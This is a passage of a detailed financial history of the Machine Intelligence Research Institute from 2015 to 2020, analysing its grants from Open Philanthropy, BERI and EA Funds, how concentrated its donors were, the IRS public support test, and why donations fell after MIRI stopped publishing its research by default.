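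Beckstead led the first investigation, in 2016. Daniel Dewey, who handled grants on AI risk, and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, took part in the decision. According to Open Philanthropy, they considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. After mostly unfavourable technical reviews, they settled on $500,000. They saw a strong chance of renewing the grant the next year, but did not expect to renew it for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

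In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's new results. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was slightly less than under the option rejected in 2016, but the grant ran a year longer, so the total was $750,000 higher.

MIRI still received only a small share of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. By Open Philanthropy's count, its 2017 AI grants came to about $40 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI. Three grants for technical safety research made up another $6.5 million, with more than half going to MIRI and the rest to university groups at Berkeley and Stanford.

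Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's yearly budget. A payment of $1.25 million would have covered roughly half of the budget MIRI originally forecast for 2018, but it covered only about a third of what MIRI actually spent that year.

The smaller 2018 grant was the restricted one, which MIRI used to pay two people to retrain. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's explanation, describes stipends for programmers and other technical people. MIRI planned to pay for three to six months of each person's time. The grant counts towards MIRI's income but did not support its own research.

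### How a committee set the 2019 grant

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy made a second general grant while the first still had a payment left. This time no single officer chose the amount. Open Philanthropy had found it hard to decide how much to give its larger grantees in effective altruism, and even harder to know each one well enough to oversee it properly. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure it tried instead.

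The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors they trusted. Members read material the organisations had submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees, and could vote to save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' figures to set each grant.

An average can be very different from a majority decision. Suppose three of five members would give an organisation nothing and the other two would each give it $5 million. It would get nothing under a majority vote but $2 million under an average. Open Philanthropy wanted to leave room for individual judgement because it practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Because the final figure was an average, it doesn't show whether most members moderately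 favoured MIRI or a few strongly did.

The 2016 reviewers had a narrower task, judging the quality of particular results and whether the topics were relevant to the dangers of AI. Committee members compared whole organisations, and could favour MIRI for its staff, its recruitment or its need for money without having a view on its theorems. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* described the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI as similar to those in earlier write-ups. The larger sum is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to think better of the research.

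Open Philanthropy also admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it would have liked. It believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were "deeper than is actually the case". A donor who gave to MIRI in 2019 because Open Philanthropy had just increased its support was relying on an average of informed opinions rather than a new study of MIRI's work.

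### Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's income

MIRI received the multi-year grants in instalments, so the award totals don't show how much it was paid in any one year. The table therefore compares the payments with the contributions and expenses on MIRI's tax returns.

| Year | Paid by Open Philanthropy | Share of contributions | Equivalent share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No direct grant | 0% | 0% |
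| 2016 | $0.50 million | 22% | 28% |
| 2017 | $1.25 million | 21% | 59% |
| 2018 | $1.40 million | 25% | 38% |
| 2019 | $2.31–2.84 million | 51–62% | 38–47% |

MIRI listed a single payment of $1.25 million in October 2017. Under accrual accounting, the whole $3.75 million could in principle have counted as income that year, but that would have left only $2.1 million from everyone else, less than the December campaign alone raised.

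For 2019, Longterm Wiki lists $2.31 million from Open Philanthropy, which is the last $1.25 million of the 2017 grant plus about $1.06 million from the 2019 grant. A later announcement supports this total. In it, MIRI (2020) described a payment of about $1.06 million due in 2020 as the second half of the 2019 grant, and expected nothing more from the 2017 grant. By that figure, Open Philanthropy supplied just over half of the contributions on MIRI's 2019 return.

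That figure is probably too low, because Open Philanthropy added money to the award in November 2019. The two halves of $1.06 million total $2.12 million, and the award now stands at $2,652,500, so the addition must have been about $530,000. MIRI did not include it in the money it still expected in April 2020, so most or all of it had probably arrived by then. If MIRI received it in 2019, Open Philanthropy paid about $2.84 million that year, or 62% of contributions.

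Either figure means that Open Philanthropy's share at least doubled in a year, partly because other funders' giving fell from $4.12 million in 2018 to at most $2.24 million in 2019. If Open Philanthropy had paid $1.4 million again, as it did in 2018, its share would still have risen to at least 38%. Its payments grew much more slowly relative to MIRI's spending, and even with the November addition they stayed slightly below the intended half of the budget.

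### Tallinn's money through BERI

Andrew Critch, a researcher MIRI had hired in 2015, founded BERI in 2017. That September, BERI announced its first two grants, of $100,000 each, to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. BERI gave MIRI another $100,000 during the December campaign.

Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme that same month, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. That gift came too late to pay for the September grant, which may have been funded by earlier money from him or by another donor. He had given BERI more than $7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $403,890 in July 2017, but for staff and work with a university research centre, not for grants to others.

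Critch ran BERI, the charity through which the money passed. *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, a 2019 announcement, also called him "instrumental" in making the grants that Tallinn's donations funded, and said he was expected to keep advising Tallinn independently. MIRI's grants from BERI depended largely on a donor who had supported MIRI for years and an advisor who had worked there. Both knew MIRI far better than an outside foundation could, but they were also less likely to be sceptical of it.

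The $600,000 that BERI gave in early 2019 was three times what it had given in 2017. MIRI expected another $600,000 in early 2020 and included it in the reserves estimate it gave donors during its 2019 campaign, but BERI gave $300,000. The difference would have covered about two weeks of MIRI's spending at its 2020 rate.

During 2019, BERI handed over responsibility for Tallinn's grants to organisations, and the new Survival and Flourishing Fund took on some of them. The fund was still accepting applications in early October 2019, so MIRI can have received little or none of its money before 2020. According to EA Forum, the fund had given MIRI nearly $900,000 by July 2022. It also matched $1.6 million of donations in MIRI's December 2025 campaign.

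### The Long-Term Future Fund

Effective altruists who wanted to improve the distant future but did not want to pick a charity could give to the Centre for Effective Altruism's Long-Term Future Fund. Until the summer of 2018, Beckstead alone decided where the money went. As he left the post, he gave away everything he still managed. This included $917,002 from the fund, more than half of which ($488,994) went to MIRI.

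In EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), he explained that he set the grants roughly in proportion to each organisation's number of staff, but tilted them somewhat towards MIRI because donors had put more into this fund than into a second one he managed. He did not make a fresh comparison of the recipients' work to set the amounts. He thought these organisations were much less short of money than they used to be, so he suggested they use the grants to save employees' time, for example through better electronics or childcare. They were free to raise salaries or spend the money on something else.

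The fund had many donors, but this did little to spread decision-making power. Beckstead had also investigated the Open Philanthropy grant that paid MIRI $1.25 million in 2018. The two sums total $1.74 million, nearly a third of MIRI's contributions that year. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, a guide for donors, called him "probably the most important financer" of AI safety work. It expressed respect for his judgement but said the field's health should not depend on one person.

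A team of managers took over the fund and gave MIRI much less. The team made its first grants quickly, to finish before the busiest season for donations, and $40,000 of the $95,500 went to MIRI. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) explains the grant in three sentences, calling MIRI's research one promising approach and noting that MIRI believed it could use more money productively.

The next round, in the spring of 2019, was far larger, but MIRI received only $50,000 of the $875,150. The managers voted independently and then discussed the results. Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote the case for MIRI in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), thought very highly of MIRI. He recommended a small grant because its finances were already solid and other projects would gain more from each extra dollar. He wrote that he would have thought very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give away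 each year.

Habryka was not sure that this reasoning was right. If a few organisations do most of the good because of their people and their choice of problem, then more money should keep producing good results long after their first needs are met. But a funder may be unable to tell which organisations those are, and may learn more by supporting many. A charity with too much money may also hire too fast and lose focus. He ended up "confused about the marginal value" of giving MIRI more. The grant was therefore small because of his view of MIRI's finances, rather than a low opinion of MIRI.

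### The 2020 grant and Moskovitz's gift

Open Philanthropy's committee also set the amount of MIRI's next grant, $7,703,750 over two years, which MIRI announced in April 2020. Good Ventures supplied $6,243,750 of it, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The remaining $1.46 million was to have come from Ben Delo, but other funders provided it. With the last payment from the 2019 grant, this averaged $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of the budgets MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021, more than the half Open Philanthropy had earlier aimed to pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund gave another $100,000 at about the same time.

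These seem to have been the last grants from either funder for some time. Open Philanthropy's five awards from 2016 to 2020 add up to $14.76 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund's four add up to $678,994. EA Forum's profile of MIRI gives totals through July 2022 of "over $14.7 million" and "over $670,000", which are too close to these sums to include another sizable grant.

Early in 2026 Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, more than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. MIRI named him as the donor, not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so the gift is not evidence that the foundation's staff had changed their view of MIRI, although his fortune had also paid for most of what they recommended between 2016 and 2020.

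## How much of the money came from a few sources

In each year from 2015 to 2018, three to six sources supplied between a third and two-thirds of MIRI's contributions. The exact share depends on which donors are grouped as one source, and on whether the source is whoever owned the money or whoever decided where it went.

### The sources MIRI named

MIRI's annual reviews name the year's most important sources. The table shows the combined amount from those sources as a share of MIRI's own total for the year.

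| Year | Sources MIRI named | Sum | MIRI's total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Anonymous funder $219,000; Future of Life Institute $166,943; REG and its parent foundation $137,023 | $522,966 | $1,584,109 | 33% |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy $500,000; Blake Borgeson $300,000; REG $93,548; Future of Life Institute $83,309 | $976,857 | $2,285,200 | 43% |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy $1.25M; anonymous Ethereum investor $1.01M; Vitalik Buterin $764,970; Christian Calderon $367,575; three poker players $295,899; BERI $200,000 | $3.89M | $5.85M | 66% |
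| 2018 | Open Philanthropy $1.4M; second anonymous Ethereum investor $1.02M; Long-Term Future Fund $529,000; PokerStars $115,000 | $3.06M | $5.1M | 60% |

MIRI wrote these lists mainly to explain why its income had changed, not to rank its funders. For 2015, Bourgon named only new funders, leaving out returning supporters however much they gave, so 33% is a minimum. The 2018 list leaves out the Double Up Drive's $229,000, which was twice the PokerStars gift, because MIRI counted it as part of its campaign. Including it raises the 2018 share to about 65%. Dividing the original sum by the larger total on the tax return lowers the share to 56%.

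MIRI's list for 2016 can be checked against its tax return for that year. The published copy omits the large contributors' names but shows how much each gave. It includes contributions of $532,000, $300,000, $114,894, $67,350 and $55,522, which together make up 47% of the year's contributions. None of them matches the Future of Life Institute's $83,309. Adding that grant brings the share to just over half, compared with 43% from MIRI's list. The largest entry is probably Open Philanthropy's $500,000 plus a small grant for AI Impacts, which Open Philanthropy began supporting in December 2016 and later funded through MIRI.

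REG and the Long-Term Future Fund pooled many people's gifts. Without them, the shares fall to 24% in 2015, 39% in 2016 and 50% in 2018. These lower figures better measure how much MIRI relied on a few people's money, but they can understate how much of the funding a few people decided on, since Beckstead alone awarded most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2018.

The number of named sources also varies from year to year, which makes the years hard to compare. The next table counts only the two largest known sources each year, uses the contributions on MIRI's tax returns as listed by ProPublica, and extends the comparison to 2019.

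| Year | Two largest known sources | Their share | Everyone else gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Anonymous funder, Future of Life Institute | 24% | $1.20M |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, Borgeson | 35% | $1.48M |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, Ethereum investor | 39% | $3.59M |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy, second Ethereum investor | 44% | $3.10M |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy, BERI | 64–76% | $1.11–1.64M |

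The 2019 figure is a range because it is unclear when Open Philanthropy paid the money it added that November. By this count, funding became more concentrated every year, including 2018, when the share from MIRI's named sources fell. Everyone else's giving tripled between 2015 and 2017, but by 2019 it had fallen back to roughly its 2015 and 2016 level.

### Gift sizes in the December 2017 campaign

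MIRI published a breakdown of donations by gift size for its largest campaign. The first three rows below use the amounts MIRI reported. The last row is derived from its count of 358 donors, with the three poker players treated as one donor.

| Group | Donors | Total | Share of campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named large donors | 5 | $1,590,796 | 64% |
| $5,000–$50,000 | 42 | $631,595 | 25% |
| $500–$5,000 | 75 | $113,556 | 5% |
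| Under $500 | about 236 | less than $118,000 | less than 5% |

Subtracting the first three rows from the campaign total of $2,504,625 leaves $168,678. Even if all 236 remaining donors had given just under $500, they would have supplied less than $118,000, so at least $50,000 must have come from somewhere else. One unnamed gift of slightly more than $50,000 could account for the difference, as could employers' matching money if MIRI included it in the total but not in the size groups.

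The roughly 311 donors who gave less than $5,000 each contributed at most $282,000 in total, less than Calderon gave by himself.

The cryptocurrency boom left this campaign's donations unusually concentrated among a few donors, but they were unequal even without the five largest donors. Of the remaining $914,000, 69% came from the 42 donors in the $5,000–$50,000 group, who gave an average of about $15,000 each. These people were MIRI's main source of support apart from foundations and the very rich. Their gifts in that one month would have covered 30% of MIRI's spending in 2017, but only about a tenth of its spending in 2019.

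The breakdown covers a single month. It leaves out the two largest payments of 2017, from Open Philanthropy and the first Ethereum investor, so it understates how much of the year's money came from a few sources.

### The public support test

Under US tax law, a charity that depends too heavily on a few private donors becomes a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. To avoid this, a charity like MIRI normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support for the period.

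Siviq's copy of the 2018 return contains the calculation for 2014–2018:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions over five years | $16,464,297 |
| Total support, including interest, dividends and other income | $16,790,588 |
| Cap per donor (2% of total support) | $335,812 |
| Gifts above the cap, all donors combined | $5,284,643 |
| Public support (contributions minus gifts above the cap) | $11,179,654 |
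| Public support as a share of total support | 66.6% |

MIRI passed with twice the share it needed. Its share had been 58.4% on the 2015 return, 67.0% in 2016 and 65.7% in 2017. It changed little after 2016, even as MIRI's two largest sources supplied a growing part of its income.

Part of the reason is that the cap rises with total support, so more of a large gift could count as public support as MIRI grew. The cap was about $152,000 on the 2016 return, and Borgeson's $300,000 gift exceeded it by $148,000. Two years later the cap was $336,000, and the same gift would have counted in full.

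The cap also does not apply to money from government bodies or other publicly supported charities. If someone gives MIRI $1 million directly, about $336,000 counts as public support, but if they give it through a publicly supported charity, the whole $1 million counts. The test can therefore treat one rich person's gift as broad public support. BERI's grants, for example, would not have counted towards Tallinn's personal cap, even though he supplied most of BERI's money.

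### Who paid Open Philanthropy's grants

How the money was paid matters most for MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy. It described itself as recommending grants, which doesn't show who paid them. The cap would apply to a payment from Good Ventures, because it is a private foundation, but not to a payment from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts.

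Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists that year's grant, but a database entry does not show which account the money came from.

The 2018 tax return provides stronger evidence. If the cap did not apply to Open Philanthropy's money, other donors must account for the whole $5.28 million above it. To see whether they could, suppose that MIRI's largest known individual donors gave everything they have ever given, apart from the gifts of 2021, during 2014–2018. The amounts above the cap would then be:

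- $1.36 million from the two anonymous Ethereum investors
- $1.30 million from Tallinn
- $0.70 million from Buterin
- $1.16 million from Loren Merritt, Edwin Evans, Richard Schwall, Borgeson and Calderon together

This comes to about $4.5 million, which is still about $770,000 too little. The actual total must have been much smaller, because Tallinn and Evans had been giving since at least 2010. Thiel and McCaleb add nothing to the total, because neither gave more than the cap in 2014 and Thiel stopped giving after that.

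If the cap did apply, known donors could easily account for the $5.28 million above it. Open Philanthropy had paid MIRI $3.15 million by the end of 2018, of which $2.81 million was above the cap. The Ethereum investors, Buterin's December 2017 gift and Calderon bring the total above the cap to about $4.6 million, leaving $0.65 million for long-standing donors such as Tallinn and Merritt. Donors MIRI has not named, or intermediary charities that its accountants chose to cap, could also explain part of the $5.28 million. But the most likely explanation is that Good Ventures itself paid most or all of Open Philanthropy's grants.

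On that reading, Open Philanthropy, the two Ethereum investors, Buterin and Calderon together gave $6.3 million, or 38% of MIRI's contributions over the five years. Under the test, about $1.7 million of that still counted as public support.

### Income that depended on a few decisions

MIRI's yearly income, like its campaign totals, rose and fell with the decisions of a few large donors, and the swings became larger after 2019. Contributions more than tripled in 2021, mostly because of two donors, then fell by 94% to $1.6 million in 2022.

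Income from a few large sources could still be predictable. Open Philanthropy was by far MIRI's largest source in 2019, but MIRI had known since October 2017 that $1.25 million of that money was coming. The Ethereum gifts were smaller and much harder to plan around, because MIRI could not know whether either investor would give again. A multi-year grant let MIRI hire with some confidence until renewal, when a refusal would have removed about half of its income at once.

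### Funders who knew one another

Four funders are safer than one only if they make their decisions separately. Suppose each has a 1 in 5 chance of stopping in a given year. The chance of losing all four that year is 1 in 625 if they decide independently, but 1 in 5 if they all follow the same adviser. MIRI's funders were somewhere between these extremes.

Some of the donors with the closest ties to MIRI served on its board. Evans chaired it without pay from at least 2014 until 2022, according to ProPublica, and remained one of MIRI's largest individual donors. Borgeson first appears as a director on the 2018 return, two years after his $300,000 gift, so two of the five voting members that year were major donors. MIRI also credited him with substantial help in recruiting staff. Board members had to abstain from votes in which they had a conflict of interest, but that rule did not cover their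 own decisions to give to MIRI. Evans and Borgeson could see more of MIRI's work than most donors could, so their support was better informed, but it is also weaker evidence of what an outsider would have concluded.

Tallinn gave to MIRI himself and was also connected to two of the other sources, BERI and the Future of Life Institute. A donor reading MIRI's list of funders could easily have assumed that all three had decided independently to support it.

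Advice linked the smaller donors to the larger ones. In December 2016, when supporters made up the shortfall from the autumn campaign, MIRI thanked four people for publicly recommending it:

- Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst
- Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford
- Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy
- Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy

The careers charity 80,000 Hours repeated Dewey's and Beckstead's recommendations. Two of the four recommenders worked for MIRI's largest funder, and a third worked at an institute that had run a month-long series of talks with MIRI that year. MIRI said only that the recommendations may have motivated some of that month's donors.

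Bourgon estimated that REG was responsible for close to $200,000 in 2015, including gifts that donors sent directly to MIRI on REG's recommendation. That was about an eighth of the year's contributions, and some $63,000 more than MIRI recorded as coming from REG and its parent foundation. MIRI's records list each of those direct donors as a separate source, although they all gave on REG's recommendation.

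Open Philanthropy kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because a larger one might have influenced other people by looking like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it was less worried about this, because it had made more grants in the field and a large one to MIRI would stand out less.

These ties do not show that any funder gave as a favour. Few people took AI risk seriously in 2015, so many of them would have met regardless of how carefully they judged MIRI. Some large sources may have been separate from this circle. MIRI has not disclosed whether the anonymous Ethereum investors knew its other funders, and the Future of Life Institute used a review panel to choose its grants.

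It is equally hard to tell why Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund both seem to have stopped making sizable grants to MIRI at about the same time, after 2020. Their shared advisers could explain the timing, but MIRI received more than $20 million from other donors the following year, so each funder could have decided independently that MIRI no longer needed its money.

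## Why giving fell in 2018 and 2019

Contributions to MIRI fell 6% in 2018 and another 18% in 2019, to $4.55 million, according to its tax returns. MIRI counted 637 contributors in 2018, 16% fewer than the year before. The number of new donors fell 27%, while the number of returning donors kept rising. The yearly fundraising campaign raised $2.5 million in 2017, $0.95 million in 2018 and $0.60 million in 2019, a much faster decline than in total income.

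After the last of these campaigns, MIRI published eight possible reasons for the shortfall: lower ether prices, its private research, changes to US tax law, fewer matching offers, diminishing returns as it grew, chance variation in the arrival of large donors, supporters leaving earning to give for direct work, and donors giving early, in 2017 and 2018. It did not know how much each mattered, and several could be true at once.

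### How much there is to explain

A few sources account for most of the campaign's decline. The table subtracts cryptocurrency, the Double Up Drive's match and a grant from BERI. The poker players paid their 2017 match in bitcoin, so the table counts it as cryptocurrency.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign total | $2.50M | $0.95M | $0.60M |
| Cryptocurrency | $1.65M | $0.06M | – |
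| Double Up Drive | – | $0.23M | – |
| BERI | $0.10M | – | – |
| Everything else | $0.75M | $0.66M | at most $0.60M |

The remaining giving fell by about 12% in 2018 and at least 9% in 2019. This made up roughly $150,000 of the total fall of $1.9 million over the two years.

Funders other than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI at least $1.9 million less in 2019 than in 2018. The second Ethereum investor's $1.02 million gift did not recur, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $479,000 less, and the campaign raised $346,000 less. BERI's $600,000 offset part of the loss. The remaining fall, between $0.6 million and $1.2 million, was in other gifts outside the campaign, about which MIRI published very little.

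### Ether prices, matching and luck

Lower ether prices explain the 2018 decline well, since gifts of cryptocurrency fell by more than total income did. They explain little of the decline in the 2019 campaign. MIRI received only about $57,000 in cryptocurrency during its 2018 campaign, so losing all of it would account for a sixth of the 2019 drop. Ether was also worth about $130 at the end of both 2018 and 2019. Some donors told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price before giving again, which helps explain why income did not return to its 2017 level.

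The loss of matching money explains most of the 2019 campaign's fall. The campaign raised $346,000 less than the 2018 one, and about $244,000 (70%) of that was matching money that the Double Up Drive and WeTrust had provided in 2018. MIRI suggested that having fewer matches also made the campaign less attractive to supporters who wanted their gifts to bring in other people's money. This may also have contributed, since excluding matching money, supporters gave about $600,000 in 2018 and at most $555,000 in 2019, or about $490,000 if their employers matched as much as before. But matching cannot explain the decline in 2018, when MIRI received slightly more matching money than the year before.

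MIRI pointed to the role of chance, saying that its campaigns depend on a few large donors, many of whom do not return. If two such donors gave in an average year, and each decided independently, about one campaign in seven would have none, even with no change in anyone's opinion of MIRI. The 2019 campaign, which had no gift above $100,000, could easily have been one of these. This explanation is almost impossible to test, because the accounts would look the same whether a large donor stayed away because of MIRI's secrecy or had only ever meant to give once.

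### Taxes, careers and timing

A US tax law that took effect in 2018 made many donations more expensive. Taxpayers can deduct either a standard amount or certain expenses, including gifts to charity. The law raised the standard amount for a single person from $6,350 to $12,000 and capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000.

For example, an unmarried programmer might pay $15,000 in state tax and give MIRI $2,400, close to its usual average gift. Under the old rules, the state tax alone exceeded the standard deduction, so the whole gift was deductible. Under the new rules, only $10,000 of the state tax counts, so the programmer's deductible expenses total $12,400 and only $400 of the gift reduces taxable income. At a tax rate of 30%, the saving from the gift falls from $720 to $120.

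If the tax law mattered, ordinary American giving should have dropped in 2018, and its growth did slow. NPTechNews' *Online giving to nonprofits grew by only 1% in 2018* (2019) names the law as one of several possible causes, along with the fading of political donations that followed the 2016 election. MIRI's 12% fall in ordinary campaign gifts that year fits this pattern. The further fall in 2019 fits less well, because the law did not change again, and donors who had hurried to give in December 2017, before the change, had less reason to hold back by 2019.

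MIRI also thought that some supporters had stopped earning to give because 80,000 Hours had come to favour direct work. This is plausible, since losing ten of the mid-sized donors of December 2017, who gave about $15,000 each on average, would account for the whole $150,000 decline in ordinary campaign gifts. MIRI was recruiting programmers, so it may have hired a few of its own donors. But it did not report how many donors had changed careers, and the number of returning donors grew in 2018, which suggests that few had stopped giving by then.

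Finally, MIRI's own advice may have brought some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018, because its staff had leaned towards giving now when supporters asked whether to give now or later. If so, giving should have recovered once those donors were ready to give again. By 21 December 2020, donors other than Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $1.1 million that year, no more than comparable donors gave in 2019. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because MIRI held no campaign in 2020 and its tax return for that year lists about $1.2 million more than it had counted by 21 December, some of which may have been late December gifts.

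### A larger budget

Some donors may have thought an extra dollar would do less at MIRI, which had a budget of about $6 million, than at a smaller group. At least one funder, Habryka, thought so and recommended only a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 because MIRI's finances were already solid.

The outcome of the 2019 campaign supports his reasoning, because MIRI lost little when donors gave elsewhere that December. It missed its goal by $400,000, about three weeks of its planned spending for 2020. It said that it could still pursue most of its growth plans and that it had begun 2020 with enough cash to last 1.2 to 1.4 years, just below the range it had asked donors to help it reach.

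### Research kept private

Secrecy is the only item on the list that MIRI had predicted. MIRI's *2018 Update*, written by Soares, appeared on 22 November 2018, four days before that year's campaign opened. It announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because publication would bring a specific safety benefit.

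One of Soares's reasons was that ideas about controlling powerful machines might also help people to build them. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest error a calculation could contain. It makes computing more reliable but no faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a picture of a cat, but researchers relied on it to develop systems that can. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, so he preferred to wait before publishing.

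He also wanted his colleagues to think more freely. Some had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet had time to consider. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them share an idea with one another at once and examine its risks only if they wanted to publish it.

Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that many people would find unfinished work useful. He compared MIRI's research to the physicist Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their ideas into a few equations.

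Soares expected the policy to have three drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less criticism from outside, and would have "a harder time attracting funding" because donors could see less of what they were paying for. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It now seemed workable partly because money was less of a constraint, thanks in part to the donors of 2017. The policy then put off some later donors.

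### What donors made of it

Several donors told MIRI that its policy of keeping research private made the organization difficult to support. Some disagreed with the policy itself. Others felt they could not compare MIRI with other organizations they might support without more published work.

A donor who wrote a long yearly review of AI safety research raised both objections. This reviewer had supported MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking and hard to replace. The December 2018 review ended with a decision not to give: "I cannot in good faith do so this year given their lack of disclosure." The 2019 edition repeated the sentence. Secrecy was the main reason, but in both years the reviewer also mentioned the size of MIRI's budget.

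The reviewer accepted that some safety research might have to be secret, and did not want donors to push anyone into publishing something dangerous. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because it was hiding misconduct. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so donors who fund secret research risk funding charlatans, while refusing to fund it gives researchers a financial reason to reveal what they should not. The reviewer also feared that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to the people it needed to attract.

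Another supporter, replying to the 2019 review, still endorsed giving to MIRI. MIRI's technical papers had rarely changed this person's mind, because most were too confusing to judge. The decision to give had always been "a question of whether I trust the epistemology of the leadership at MIRI", or roughly how well its leaders reason. Someone who gives on that basis loses little when MIRI stops publishing papers. The supporter also doubted that outsiders had checked MIRI's research much more closely when it was public. Another participant objected that Open Philanthropy had done so, and had given more after seeing a published result. The supporter agreed, and wanted MIRI to keep writing up at least a few clear results.

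MIRI kept the policy, and in its 2019 appeal it referred donors to the previous year's explanation. It described some of its published work but warned that this was not representative of its work as a whole. It also quoted Soares's view that the private research, though slow, was "on a productive track". The reviewer gave such reports little weight, reasoning that they mostly reflect how inclined an organisation is to sell itself. MIRI had also suggested that the reviewer mention a decision theory paper newly accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, as a sign that academics were engaging with its work. MIRI had presented that paper at a conference in 2017, so its acceptance did not help in judging the newer, private projects.

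The announcement came too late to explain most of the fall in donors in 2018. The campaign took place after the policy was public, yet the number of people who gave to it fell only from 358 to 348. The number who gave only at other times of the year fell by about a hundred, and nearly all of them would have decided before the announcement. But they might have noticed that MIRI was already publishing less. The reviewer thought it had put out "essentially nothing" in 2018 apart from a handful of pieces.

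Secrecy could explain more of the decline in 2019, but its visible effect was small. Ordinary campaign gifts fell by about $60,000, or somewhat more if the 2019 total includes much cryptocurrency. Even if secrecy caused the whole drop, the loss was about 1% of MIRI's spending that year. The loss would have been larger if secrecy also kept away one or two people who would have given hundreds of thousands of dollars.

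### Who was left to judge the work

Individuals gave less in 2019, while institutions gave more. Open Philanthropy, BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $1.9 million in 2018 and between $3.0 million and $3.5 million in 2019. Giving from everyone else fell from about $3.6 million to at most $1.6 million, and it fell by well over a third even if the Ethereum investor's 2018 gift is excluded.

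Deciding whether the private research deserved support therefore fell increasingly to a few funders who knew MIRI better than most donors could. In 2018 the reviewer had suggested that major donors might read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else, but knew of no such arrangement. Even the funders who knew MIRI well may not have seen this research.

### What became of the research

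In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares reported that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find a new basis for building AI that people could reliably direct, without using gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus. Soares was unsure whether they had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable machines might arrive.

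Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or turned to different experiments. The older work on agent foundations continued. MIRI spent about $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020. It described the research directions begun in 2017 as its largest focus in those years, but the money also funded other programmes.

A research project can be worth trying and still fail, so the failure does not prove that donors were right to hold back. It does show how little information they had. Only a year earlier, Soares had told them to expect more exciting results soon, and they had no way to check. MIRI reported the failure itself, and did so plainly, which counts against the reviewer's suspicion that secrecy might be hiding misconduct.

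MIRI held no fundraising campaign that winter because it preferred to appeal to donors once its plans were firmer. It had already counted about $6.4 million in support for the year, five-sixths of it from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

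## What persuaded funders, and whether technical judgement moved the money

Some of MIRI's funders explained in writing why they gave. Together they offered six kinds of reason, and most relied on several.

| Reason | Funder | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical merit | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | "a very positive review" of one result by a leading researcher |
| Early work on a neglected problem | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | MIRI had written about the problem in depth "as early as 2001" |
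| Trust in MIRI's staff | Oliver Habryka, for EA Funds, 2019 | "I have a lot of trust in their decision-making" |
| Endorsement by respected insiders | Nick Beckstead, for Open Philanthropy, December 2016 | two people "I place great trust in" wanted a larger grant |
| Backing several uncertain approaches | EA Funds, 2018 | "one promising approach to AI alignment research" |
| Enlarging the field | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | MIRI would "increase the total supply of technical researchers" |

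Alignment here means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Of the six reasons for funding MIRI, only technical merit depends directly on the quality of its mathematics. A funder could accept the other five without following the proofs.

### Open Philanthropy's two decisions

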